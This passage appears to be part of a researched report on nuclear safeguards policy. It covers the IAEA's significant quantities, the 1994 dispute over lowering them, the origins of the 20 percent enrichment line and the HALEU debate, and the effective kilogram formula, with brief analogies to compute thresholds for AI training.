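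The same arithmetic would apply to inspectors accounting for computing power. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed performs about 3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If inspectors could measure total use with an error of 1 percent, the smallest hidden training run they could reliably detect from the yearly total would be about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the size of the runs that Scher and colleagues would ban. Inspectors would therefore need to examine individual jobs.

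### Where safeguards duties begin

A state's duties depend on how far the material has been processed, not on whether it amounts to a significant quantity. The IAEA's model agreement excludes mining and ore processing from safeguards. If uranium or thorium is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, the state only has to report importing it or exporting it to a non-nuclear-weapon state, unless the material is for a specifically non-nuclear purpose. Once the material is pure enough, the full procedures apply when it leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when the state imports it.

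The full procedures therefore apply to a kilogram of purified uranium leaving a conversion plant, unless the state obtains an exemption, but not to a thousand tonnes of ore at a mine. A state with an Additional Protocol must also give the IAEA information about its uranium mines.

Some duties begin years before a nuclear facility receives any material. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorise a new facility, and add details as the project progresses. This gives inspectors time to plan how they will measure the material and where to put cameras and seals.

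## The dispute over lowering the significant quantities

In the summer of 1994, German police seized several batches of plutonium and enriched uranium that smugglers had apparently taken out of Russia. Newspapers compared the seizures with the amount needed for a bomb, but their figures for plutonium ranged from just under 6 kilograms to 10. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought all these figures were too high. They partly blamed the IAEA's significant quantities (SQs), which reporters and officials used to estimate how many bombs a country or a gang could make.

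On 18 August, Cochran and Paine asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, to cut the significant quantities for weapon-usable material about eightfold, from 8 kilograms to 1 for plutonium and uranium-233, and from 25 kilograms to 3 for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). They also wrote to the US Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and published their calculations four days later. Their revised 1995 report reprints the letters and the newspaper coverage, which include both sides of the argument.

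### The case for an eightfold cut

The IAEA's values do not account for builders with highly sophisticated techniques. Cochran and Paine objected that American designers had known these techniques by the early 1950s and that the open literature now discussed them. They also pointed out that safeguards cover technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany. Since the IAEA uses the same values everywhere, they argued, it should choose values that suit a capable builder rather than a beginner.

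They also wanted the SQ set well below the minimum needed for a weapon, as a safety margin, because a state could take a little material from each of several sites. They called the IAEA's allowance for manufacturing losses imprudent, since a builder could recover much of the lost material.

Cochran and Paine used North Korea to show why the figures mattered outside the IAEA. The CIA believed the country had separated 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium, which officials took to be enough for one or two bombs. Cochran and Paine thought it could be enough for five or more.

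American regulators already used lower figures at home. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied its strictest security and accounting rules to any licensee holding a "formula quantity", which it calculated as follows:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of plutonium + grams of uranium-233) ≥ 5,000

The limit is 2 kilograms of plutonium, 5 kilograms of uranium-235, or 1 kilogram of plutonium together with 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Only uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts. The Energy Department used the same 2 and 5 kilograms for metal and other very pure products, but 6 kilograms of plutonium and 20 kilograms of uranium-235 for many other forms. A security threshold can reasonably be lower than the amount a bomb requires, because a guard should stop a thief who has taken only part of that amount. These rules are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear.

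### How soon a fuel plant would fail the test

Each year, 15 kilograms of plutonium get stuck in Cochran and Paine's hypothetical fuel plant, and the operator can measure that amount only to within 10 percent. The uncertainty therefore grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. It would take about five years to approach the current SQ of 8 kilograms, but it would exceed an SQ of 1 kilogram within the first year.

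With the lower significant quantity, the IAEA would have to ask the operator to stop work and clean out the equipment in the first year instead of the fifth. Cochran and Paine calculated that during those four extra years, the growing uncertainty could hide another six bombs' worth of plutonium, at 1 kilogram a bomb.

Their test is lenient because a plant fails only when the uncertainty is as large as the SQ. If the 10 percent is one standard deviation, inspectors can reliably detect only losses at least 3.3 times as large as the uncertainty, so the plant would fail much earlier. The table gives both results, along with a figure of 4 kilograms for comparison.

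| SQ for plutonium | Uncertainty equals one SQ after | Inspectors can no longer reliably detect the loss of one SQ after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 5 years 4 months | 1 year 7 months |
| 4 kg | 2 years 8 months | 10 months |
| 1 kg | 8 months | 10 weeks |

Most operators would accept one or two full inventories a year. At this plant, that would have been just about enough for a 4-kilogram SQ, but a 1-kilogram SQ would have required cleaning out the equipment about five times a year.

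The real fuel plant at Tokai had just run into this problem. The operator's measurements of the 69 kilograms stuck in its equipment had an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent, according to Kuperman and colleagues. That is roughly 10 kilograms, more than one SQ even at the existing value. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work boxes and remove the material, but the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, made the dispute public. The clean-out and new equipment cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for, which could still have been more than one SQ.

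### Which builder to plan for

The IAEA hardly contested the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had known for some time that its figures were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." He accepted that countries with sophisticated weapons knowledge could make a bomb with less material.

The US government had conceded much the same point six months earlier, in February 1994, when the Energy Department declassified a statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233 is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive device. The Office of Technology Assessment warned against copying this number into the IAEA's table, because an SQ also allows for manufacturing losses. But it agreed with Cochran and Paine that a builder could recover much of the lost material. The Energy Department issued no such statement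 about uranium-235, so the proposal to cut the HEU value had less official support.

Richard Garwin, a physicist and longtime government adviser on nuclear weapons, preferred a figure between the old value and NRDC's. He told *The New York Times* that the SQ for plutonium should fall "at least to four kilograms and perhaps somewhat less" if it was meant to represent a hazardous amount. William Quirk, a weapons expert at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, thought the exact number mattered less than having the debate, but he favoured a lower number if the IAEA could afford it.

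Carson Mark, a former leader of weapons work at Los Alamos, dissented most sharply. He agreed that sophisticated designers could use less material, but doubted that terrorists could, and said that announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake". Ted Taylor, who had designed bombs at the same laboratory, thought NRDC had done the public a service.

Mark's objection was a reasonable reply to the smuggling stories, in which the buyer might have been a small group. It was less convincing about safeguards, which exist mainly to detect diversion by governments. A government can employ physicists and work on the problem for years. The IAEA assumes the builder is a beginner, which may fit some of the states it inspects but does not fit Japan or Germany.

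The 4-kilogram figure had the strongest public evidence, because the Energy Department had declassified it and Garwin had endorsed it independently. The case for 1 kilogram depended on Cochran's own calculations, his reading of government documents and his conversations with anonymous weapons experts. It also depended on how much of a safety margin governments wanted, which physics cannot determine.

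The Energy Department's figure was later called the "DOE SQ". A Los Alamos report of March 2021 gives the SQ for plutonium as 8 kilograms at the IAEA and 4 at the department, "because each organization makes different assumptions about their adversary". Savannah River Site Watch, a group that monitors a nuclear weapons site in South Carolina, quotes the report in its post *DOE* (2021) and had not seen the term before. The IAEA assumes a state making its first device, while the department has to protect its own stocks from theft and so presumably assumes a thief who can get expert help.

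### The inspection bill

Kyd defended the existing values mainly on grounds of cost. The IAEA spent $68 million a year on inspections and had 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. He thought this spending could easily double if inspectors had to account for smaller cumulative losses, and said this was partly why the member states preferred the higher figures.

Bruno Pellaud, the Deputy Director General for safeguards, answered NRDC's letter on 13 September. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old, but said the IAEA had reviewed them repeatedly. Each time it had considered the masses, the mix of isotopes, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and found too little reason to change them. Pellaud did not dispute NRDC's masses. By including cost among the factors, he also confirmed that the SQ was partly a budget decision.

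He made a better technical point when he wrote that detection is a continuum, so inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss of any size. That chance is lower for smaller losses. Suppose a plant's measurements are just accurate enough to detect a loss of 8 kilograms with 95 percent probability, with false alarms in 5 percent of balances. Inspectors there would detect a loss of 4 kilograms half the time and 1 kilogram about 11 percent of the time. Pellaud's argument therefore offers some reassurance about Garwin's figure but very little about NRDC's.

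Inspectors could improve those odds without better instruments if they accepted more false alarms. The Office of Technology Assessment described halving the discrepancy that triggers an alarm as an option. At the plant in this example, the chance of detecting a 4-kilogram loss would rise from 50 to 79 percent, while false alarms would rise from 5 to 21 percent of balances. Staff would have to investigate each false alarm, and if they stopped taking alarms seriously, detection could end up worse than before.

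Moore's estimate that halving the plutonium value would double the frequency of inspections is probably too high for most plants. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the SQ mostly affects how much inspectors check on each visit, such as how many containers they sample, while the detection-time goals determine how often they come. Visits would become more frequent only at sites that hold more than the new SQ but less than the old one, such as a laboratory with 5 kilograms of plutonium. Inspections would cost more in either case.

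Doubling the IAEA's worldwide inspection budget would have cost about $68 million a year, less than the operator at Tokai spent on cleaning and re-equipping one plant. But governments had allowed the IAEA almost no real budget growth since 1985, and Japan, Germany, Britain and France would not add money even for new inspection duties that the IAEA could not refuse. Many developing countries also expected spending on technical assistance to rise with spending on safeguards, so each extra dollar for inspectors could require another for assistance.

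### The plutonium industry's objection

Japan, Russia and several European countries were investing heavily in reprocessing used fuel and making new fuel from the plutonium, and companies in this business would have had to meet the lower standard. "The hidden agenda is to shut down the reprocessing industry," said Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels. She told *The New York Times* that operators would have to refit their factories and vehicles to measure smaller quantities, which would be so expensive that nobody would do it.

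Meigs had reason to be suspicious, because Cochran told the same newspaper that the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce. But Cochran's wish to end the trade did not make his mass estimates wrong. If the cost of detecting a bomb's worth of plutonium would make the industry unprofitable, governments needed to know that before they approved more plants.

She also argued that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site and that the priority should be to get renegade countries to accept the existing standards. The first claim is hard to rely on because inspectors could have missed a diversion at a large plant. The second was stronger, since Iraq had built its weapons programme mainly in secret facilities that a smaller SQ would not have helped anyone find.

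A lower SQ would have burdened some countries more than others. In the mid-1990s Germany, Japan and Canada accounted for about 46 percent of safeguards spending, though few observers expected any of them to build a bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the change to affect mainly declared sites in countries with the largest nuclear programmes. Japan and Germany would therefore have faced more inspections at home and a larger share of the cost, which helps explain why they had little interest in it.

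### The record at plants that handle plutonium

A lower SQ would also have widened the gap between the IAEA's goals and what its inspectors could achieve. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants even with an SQ of 8 kilograms. Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by those goals, but the IAEA adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect.

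Kuperman and colleagues collected cases in which operators lost track of plutonium:

| Plant | Plutonium involved | In SQs of 8 kg | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai fuel plant, Japan | 69 kg by 1994 | 8.6 | Clean-out reduced the figure to under 10 kg |
| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 206 kg, announced in 2003 | 26 | Japan revised the figure to 59 kg |
| Sellafield, Britain | 29.6 kg in a 2005 audit | 3.7 | The operator denied any unauthorised removal |
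| Thorp reprocessing plant, Sellafield | 190 kg in leaked liquid, found in 2005 | 24 | The leak had gone unnoticed for at least eight months |
| Cadarache fuel plant, France | 8 kg expected in old equipment; 22 kg recovered by 2009 | 2.8 | The French authorities thought the total might reach 39 kg |

The European Union's inspectors, who use the same detection times as the IAEA, monitored the British and French plants. None of these cases is evidence of theft. The plutonium at Cadarache was still in the equipment, and Japan attributed most of its 206 kilograms to liquid waste, leftover fuel casings and radioactive decay. But the revised figure of 59 kilograms was still more than seven SQs, and Kuperman and colleagues doubted that anyone could calculate the adjustments so precisely.

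The Thorp leak was more troubling because the operator had described its accounting there as close to real time. To the company's credit, its safeguards staff gave the first warning, after noticing that the amounts entering the plant did not match the records. But they took months to notice the mismatch, and the goal was to do so within one month.

This record supports Cochran and Paine's view that accounting at such plants could not give timely warning. But it also suggests that a lower SQ would have achieved little there, because inspectors who cannot detect the loss of 8 kilograms cannot detect the loss of 1 kilogram either. They would need better instruments and more frequent clean-outs, or governments would have to limit the size of the plants. Kuperman and colleagues would prefer a halt to building or expanding such plants until safeguards can meet their goals.

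A lower SQ would have made more difference at small sites, where inspectors can count items and the entire stock may be a few kilograms. In 1993 the IAEA had already adopted the goal of detecting the loss of one SQ from all of a state's facilities taken together. It also increased inspections from one to four a year at sites with less than one SQ of weapon-usable material, if such sites together held more than half an SQ. These changes partly addressed Cochran and Paine's concern about a state that takes a little from several places, without changing the SQ itself.

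### Why the values have not changed

Kyd said that member states set the benchmarks, but the states that knew the most had not helped to update them. The IAEA has no weapons expertise of its own, so it relies on the nuclear-weapon states for advice. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Blix asked those states in 1990 whether the values needed revising and got no reply. An international body that set compute thresholds could have the same problem if only the leading developers knew how much training a dangerous capability required.

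The United States hesitated partly because of the cost. If governments lowered the SQ without providing more money, inspectors would have to do a harder job with the same resources. They were already falling short in 1993, when the IAEA fully met its detection-time goal at only 63 percent of the facilities with weapon-usable material. The Office of Technology Assessment thought meeting the existing time goals everywhere was probably more important than setting stricter ones, and it doubted that lowering the SQ would be the best use of any new money.

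The IAEA put its effort into finding undeclared facilities. Pellaud had told NRDC that his department was studying changes to the SQs alongside these new measures. He said it would take a proposal for a stronger system to the Board of Governors in March 1995. The reforms led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, but the SQs did not change. Kuperman and colleagues note that the IAEA's safeguards advisory group judged the inspection criteria "basically sound" in 2004.

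Not all later critics have wanted lower figures. In a 2016 article in *The Nonproliferation Review*, Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko asked whether the values needed a closer look. They compared the IAEA's categories with those of several national regulators and concluded that the IAEA might be controlling some materials too loosely and accounting for others more tightly than their risk justified. Revising the values to match risk could reduce spending on some materials and increase it on others, which would avoid part of Kyd's objection. But it would also reopen the whole table, and every government would have an interest in the values for the materials it uses.

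Moore returned to the subject in December 2025, after a dispute about reactor fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. He called any change to the SQs "politically charged" because of its effect on the IAEA's funding. He acknowledged that the system arguably has a hole if a state can divert enough material for a weapon without crossing the current levels. He wanted governments to recognise that possibility, keep evaluating it and change the values if the risk became too great, but he did not propose a new figure.

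## The 20 percent enrichment line

The fuel dispute that prompted Moore's article concerns the 20 percent border between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and high-enriched uranium (HEU). A tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent contains 197.5 kilograms of uranium-235, which counts as 2.6 significant quantities (SQs), and the IAEA aims to detect its loss within a year. A tonne of fresh fuel enriched to 20 percent contains only 2.5 kilograms more uranium-235, but it counts as 8 SQs, and the IAEA aims to detect its loss within a month.

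Uranium's properties do not change abruptly at 20 percent enrichment. The research note *On the origins and significance of the limit demarcating low-enriched uranium* calls the origin of the threshold "obscure", but American documents explain much of it.

### An export rule for research reactors

After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, the United States prepared to export small research reactors. Their designers wanted highly enriched fuel because it allows a compact core that supplies more neutrons for experiments. The US Atomic Energy Commission, then responsible for both nuclear weapons and civil nuclear power, had to decide how highly enriched the exported fuel could safely be.

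Lawrence Hafstad, the commission's director of reactor development, reported in 1954 that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory considered uranium enriched to 10 percent "not suitable for any practical weapon". Above that level, the risk depended on how much a country had. Hafstad therefore recommended exporting nothing above 20 percent and capping each country's total holdings of uranium between 10 and 20 percent. His formula allowed a country 100 kilograms of uranium at 10 percent, but only 31 kilograms at 20 percent. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, quotes the formula in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay*.

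The upper limit was partly a commercial compromise. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports that the commission allowed enrichment up to 20 percent in part because reactors using less enriched fuel would have cost more. The commission's staff also proposed telling American reactor companies about the limit so that they could revise their designs. Officials therefore expected from the start that companies would design to it.

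### How the limit on quantity disappeared

The first exports followed Hafstad's recommendations. In the mid-1960s the commission organised another study to support accounting and security rules for nuclear material inside the United States. The security rules that eventually followed exempted uranium below 20 percent, whatever the quantity. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulatory work, adopted 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its security rule. Hafstad had treated uranium between 10 and 20 percent as safe only in small amounts, but the later rules kept his 20 percent line and dropped his limit on quantity.

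The details that might explain the change are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw little danger because only research reactors used such fuel. One reactor held too little for a weapon, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would steal from several at once. The commission also took advice from an industry panel that expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made uranium at 15 or 19 percent a minor concern. But uranium was more plentiful than expected, and the predicted shift to plutonium never happened.

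Carson Mark, a senior weapons expert who later opposed a lower SQ, confirmed to Congress in 1984 that he still considered uranium usable in weapons down to 10 percent enrichment.

American officials were still divided in 1977. In the cable that listed the future SQ values, the State Department put the border for the more sensitive category at 10 percent. It said the United States would accept 20 percent, although it understood that the IAEA had practical problems with that line, and it opposed an intermediate category starting at 10 percent. According to Shea and Smith, NRC staff objected that the cable gave no reason for departing from the 20 percent used in U.S. domestic rules, and they wanted the United States to argue for 20. Their comments on this point were about consistency and did not discuss what a weapon required. The IAEA's 1980 glossary set the border at 20 percent.

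### Reactors at 19.75 percent

For much of the Cold War, the two largest suppliers, the United States and the Soviet Union, ignored the line. They used research reactors to build alliances and sent fuel enriched to more than 90 percent to about forty non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States revived the 20 percent limit for new reactor exports after India's 1974 test. The NRC's *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1986) applied a similar policy at home, generally requiring new research reactors to use LEU. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and Russia worked together to convert their exported reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75 percent.

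The line was very useful for these reactors because it gave governments a common target for removing weapon-grade uranium from universities and laboratories. In *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion*, Glaser (2005) reviewed the technical case for a level just below 20 percent, considering all the nuclear material associated with running a reactor. Lower enrichment is not automatically safer, because the fuel then contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium.

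Most commercial power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, well below the 20 percent line. But many newer designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and just under 20 percent (some American sources start the category at 5 percent). The National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023) found that most advanced reactor designs would use HALEU. Some very small reactors would not start without it.

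Most designers favour 19.75 percent, according to Kemp and colleagues. More uranium-235 makes almost every design problem easier, so designers go as high as they can without using HEU. The quarter-point gap below 20 percent presumably leaves room for errors in production and measurement. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reports Lyman's figures for two American projects, an average of 18.5 percent for TerraPower's Natrium reactor and 19.75 percent for Oklo's much smaller Aurora.

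Hafstad's formula would have allowed a country about 31 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. The new reactor designs each need hundreds to thousands of kilograms. A reactor with 3,000 kilograms of this fuel would hold almost a hundred times that national limit.

Makers of motor drives stop at 590 hertz for a similar reason, and chip makers have designed products to fit under American export limits. Designing to the limit is a legitimate and predictable response to the rule, but when many companies do it, the limit becomes harder to change. Lowering the enrichment limit to 12 percent would affect about half of reactor designs if they were spread evenly between 5 and 20 percent, but nearly all of them if most are just below 20 percent.

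### The proposal for a lower limit

Kemp and colleagues argued in June 2024 that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could be used in a practical weapon, and that one reactor might contain enough uranium to make one. They based their estimate on unclassified data and the government's earlier findings. Two of the five authors were already prominent in nuclear policy debates: Richard Garwin, who had wanted a lower SQ for plutonium in 1994, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

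They asked Congress to have the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the Energy Department's weapons programme, commission a new study by experts at the weapons laboratories. Because the department was also paying companies to develop HALEU, they wanted an independent body with security clearances to review the results. They expected the study to produce a new, lower limit for weapons-usable uranium. Based on the information available, they thought power reactor fuel should be enriched to less than 10 to 12 percent, and they believed many reactor projects could go ahead under such a limit at modest extra cost.

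They also suggested that governments could let reactors use fuel with higher enrichment but protect large amounts of it as they protect HEU. Security rules require guards to prevent theft of Category I material, but aim only to detect theft of Category II material early. HALEU reaches Category II once it contains 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and it never moves to Category I, however large the amount.

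### Replies from industry and government

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied in an open letter that September. It said research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It credited IAEA inspections for this and said the article had ignored them. It also argued that turning reactor fuel into a weapon would be highly complex, and impossible with some types of fuel.

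The safety record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those reactors used small quantities and the dispute is about large ones. The point about fuel types is better, because two reactors could use uranium of the same enrichment in forms that make it much harder to recover from one than from the other, and a limit based on percentage alone would apply equally to both.

The society objected most strongly to the United States acting alone, since governments had agreed on the existing categories through the IAEA. It also said the article contained no new information to justify a change. But the article's argument rested largely on a change in how industry planned to use the material. In a later exchange in *Science*, which Maize describes, Kemp, Lyman and Frank von Hippel answered that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security. They added that the United States had often done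 the early studies behind international standards, as it had when it first restricted HALEU exports to small amounts.

The society had a stronger point when it complained that the paper named a limit before the study it called for had been done. It also criticised *Science* for highlighting a warning that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". The IAEA's conversion times are days for HEU metal but months for any uranium below 20 percent. The warning in effect treats HALEU like HEU, so it depends on the disputed claim.

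The government took neither side. In an NNSA (2025) statement, the agency's head, Jill Hruby, wrote that the risk depended on the type of reactor and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form. She said the agency had regularly evaluated HALEU but that its reports were largely classified. She announced that it was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. She also stressed that American reactors should compete well in the world market.

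### Lyman's cable and his security category

In November 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article by Lyman on the NRC's declassified comments about the 1977 cable. He considered them important evidence about the "murky origins" of the IAEA's system, according to the opening paragraph reprinted in CND Salisbury's *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk* (2025). He argued that the comments strengthened concerns about small reactors using HALEU and showed an urgent need for an international review.

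The document partly supports his case by confirming that the United States government was prepared to set the border at 10 percent only three years before the IAEA published its glossary. It is weaker as evidence about weapons, because no formal study supported the cable's figures. It gives reason to doubt the 20 percent line but does not establish that 10 or 12 percent would be right.

Lyman (2025) argued in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* that operators should protect HALEU much like Category I material once it contains about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, which is about 101 kilograms of uranium at 19.75 percent enrichment. This threshold is four times the American formula quantity for HEU, which allows for HALEU being harder to use in weapons. He acknowledged that public reports from American national laboratories describe the direct use of HALEU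 in weapons as impractical, though not impossible.

This would restore the limit on quantity that American rules lost in the 1960s. Reactor companies could keep their designs, although operators would have to pay for stronger security. It would also avoid treating uranium enriched to 19.75 percent as an entirely different material from uranium enriched to 20 percent. The IAEA's effective kilogram, a unit that weights uranium smoothly by enrichment, avoids this too. The NRC has said that HALEU may need additional security measures.

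### Investment ahead of the study

The National Academies had apparently not published the HALEU report by early December 2026. Their webinar *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* belongs to a separate series on the future of nuclear energy and covers ways to consider safeguards earlier in reactor design. It does not replace an assessment of whether HALEU is usable in weapons.

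Government funding has moved faster. In 2018 the American nuclear industry's lobbying group asked for more than a hundred tons of HALEU a year by the late 2020s. In 2020 the Energy Department offered up to $4 billion towards two demonstration reactors that would use tonnes of it. Congress provided $700 million for civilian HALEU supplies in 2022, and later another $2.72 billion for LEU production, including HALEU. In January 2026 the department awarded General Matter and American Centrifuge Operating $900 million each to produce HALEU, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026).

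The government is also distributing HALEU it already has. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that a third round of allocations in July 2026 went to NASA, for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars, and to Radiant Industries, for a small reactor for the US Air Force. That month *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the newsletter of the NNSA's nonproliferation office, announced its largest HALEU shipment so far for American industry, in partnership with Japan. The office is responsible for limiting the spread of weapons material, and the NNSA had promised to have the risks of HALEU studied.

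When HALEU was only a research fuel, governments could have lowered the 20 percent line and redesigned or exempted a limited number of small reactors. Lowering it now could force companies to redesign reactors they have spent years developing and leave enrichment plants with a product that few customers could use. Each new contract gives more people a reason to oppose a lower limit. Similar opposition would be a particular problem for a compute trigger, because governments would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, after developers had planned around the old figure.

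The investment can still be reversed. Future demand for HALEU is uncertain because many of the reactors are still at the planning or application stage, and American rules for its commercial production, transport and use are unfinished. General Matter applied in September 2026 for a licence to build a $1.5 billion enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and plans to ask for permission to make HALEU there in 2027. It has already started preparing the site for HALEU production.

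## The effective kilogram

The effective kilogram weights uranium, plutonium and thorium, so one rule can cover all three, and it has no break at 20 percent enrichment. Its formula reached its present form in 1965, twelve years before the IAEA's advisers recommended values for the significant quantity (SQ). Unlike those values, the formula appears in binding agreements. States copy it from paragraph 104 of the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972).

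| Material | Effective kilograms per kilogram | Amount that makes one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more | Enrichment squared | 1.2 kg at 90 percent; 25 kg at 20 percent; 625 kg at 4 percent |
| Uranium between 0.5 and 1 percent, including natural uranium | 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5 percent or less | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |
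| Thorium | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

Enrichment enters the formula as a fraction, so a tonne of uranium at 4 percent comes to 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 1.6 effective kilograms. The formula is continuous at 1 percent, because 0.01 squared equals 0.0001, the fixed multiplier used just below that level. This multiplier halves at 0.5 percent. Natural uranium counts for about twice as much as it would if the formula squared its enrichment.

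### Where the square came from

In February 1960, experts from seven countries met to draft the IAEA's first safeguards rules. Their report, *The Agency's Functions Under Articles III.A.5 and 6 and XII* (IAEA, 1960), treated two tonnes of natural uranium as equal to 200 grams of fully enriched uranium, a ratio of 10,000 to 1.

The members disagreed about the amounts. Brazil's representative accepted them to avoid delaying the work, but would not defend them on technical grounds against higher amounts. France saw a technical case for the lower limits, where safeguards began, but not for the upper limits, where they applied in full. Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union wanted the Board of Governors to decide each case separately, and India considered natural uranium and thorium ordinary goods that needed no safeguards. None of the listed objections concerned how to convert one enrichment into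 another.

The IAEA's *Agency Safeguards* (1960), a provisional version from that August, kept the ratio. The system the Board approved the following January, published as *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), included an equation that divided by the square of the enrichment. The name "effective kilograms" and the present multipliers appear in the IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965). None of the 1961, 1965 and 1972 texts includes a reason for the square.

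The enrichment may be squared because this is the simplest rule that counts fully enriched uranium as 1 and uranium at 1 percent enrichment as one ten-thousandth. Squaring also makes sense because multiplying a weight of uranium by its enrichment gives the weight of uranium-235, and multiplying by enrichment again discounts uranium-235 that would need further enrichment.

In the experts' own examples, a 30-megawatt test reactor would need 1.8 inspections a year with fuel enriched to 20 percent, but 8.1 with fuel enriched to 90 percent. The reactor would use about the same amount of uranium-235 in both cases, and the 4.5-fold difference matches the ratio of the two enrichment levels.

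The square of the enrichment is a poor measure, though, of the enrichment work still to be done. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent, yet each kilogram of uranium-235 at 20 percent counts for less than a quarter as much as one at 90 percent.

Hafstad's 1954 export formula has a similar form. Its limit for uranium enriched to 10 percent equals exactly one effective kilogram, and its limit at 20 percent enrichment equals 1.24. The American delegates of 1960 may have known of the formula, but the resemblance could also be a coincidence.

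### Limits on inspectors

The unit's main purpose is to protect states from excessive inspection. Under paragraph 79, a facility gets at most one routine inspection a year if neither its stock nor its annual throughput exceeds 5 effective kilograms. For larger facilities, paragraph 80 limits inspection time. It counts in man-days, each of which allows one inspector up to eight hours at a plant. If E is the facility's stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater, the yearly allowances are:

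- **Reactors and sealed stores:** 50 man-days
- **Other facilities with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5 percent:** 30 × √E man-days, but never less than 450
- **All other facilities:** 100 + 0.4 × E man-days

A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year would have an allowance of about 2,680 man-days, enough to keep two inspectors there around the clock. A plant that separates 225 kilograms or less would have 450 man-days, which is not enough to keep even one there around the clock. Because the allowance grows with the square root of the amount of material, a plant ten times as large gets only about three times as much inspection.

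These formulas have their own step at 5 percent enrichment. Suppose a fuel plant processes 100 tonnes of uranium a year. If the uranium is enriched to just under 5 percent, E is about 250 and the allowance is 200 man-days. If it is enriched to just over 5 percent, E hardly changes but the allowance rises to about 474. A rule based on a smooth unit still has jumps if the negotiators also sort facilities into classes.

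The 5-kilogram line is older than the formulas. Under the 1961 system, a reactor that used the equivalent of 1 to 5 kilograms of fully enriched uranium a year could receive one routine inspection annually, and each further 5 kilograms allowed another. The aim was to keep the measurement error that built up between visits below 0.2 kilograms, which fits 5-kilogram bands if the error is about 4 percent. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) extended this schedule to large reactors and gave inspectors access at all times where the schedule allowed more than twelve inspections a year.

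The committee that wrote the model agreement in 1970 and 1971 replaced the number of visits with hours of work. It held 82 meetings and settled every difficult point without a vote, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971). In *Safeguards* (1971), Ungerer and four other negotiators gave their personal views of the result. Peter Kelly of Britain listed the frequency of inspections among the "seemingly insoluble problems". Ryukichi Imai of Japan wondered whether the committee would have written the paragraphs on inspection differently with more time.

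Myron Kratzer of the United States was more satisfied. He explained that many members had wanted firmer limits on the pattern and length of inspections. He also noted that the IAEA can pool the allowances for all of a state's facilities in the same class, so inspectors can spend less time at one fuel plant and more at another. A state that thinks inspectors are concentrating too heavily on particular facilities can ask for consultations.

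The model agreement also uses the effective kilogram for two smaller purposes. Any place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material counts as a "facility", even if it is not a reactor or a processing plant. A state must also notify the IAEA before it exports or imports more than one effective kilogram. For exports, it must normally do so at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping.

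### The exemption formula

The 1-kilogram limit on exempt plutonium and enriched uranium is not in effective kilograms. Paragraph 37 counts the material as follows:

- plutonium: its weight
- uranium at 20 percent or more: weight × enrichment
- uranium below 20 percent but above natural: weight × 5 × enrichment²

The two uranium formulas give the same result at 20 percent enrichment, since 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. The value therefore changes slope at that point but does not jump.

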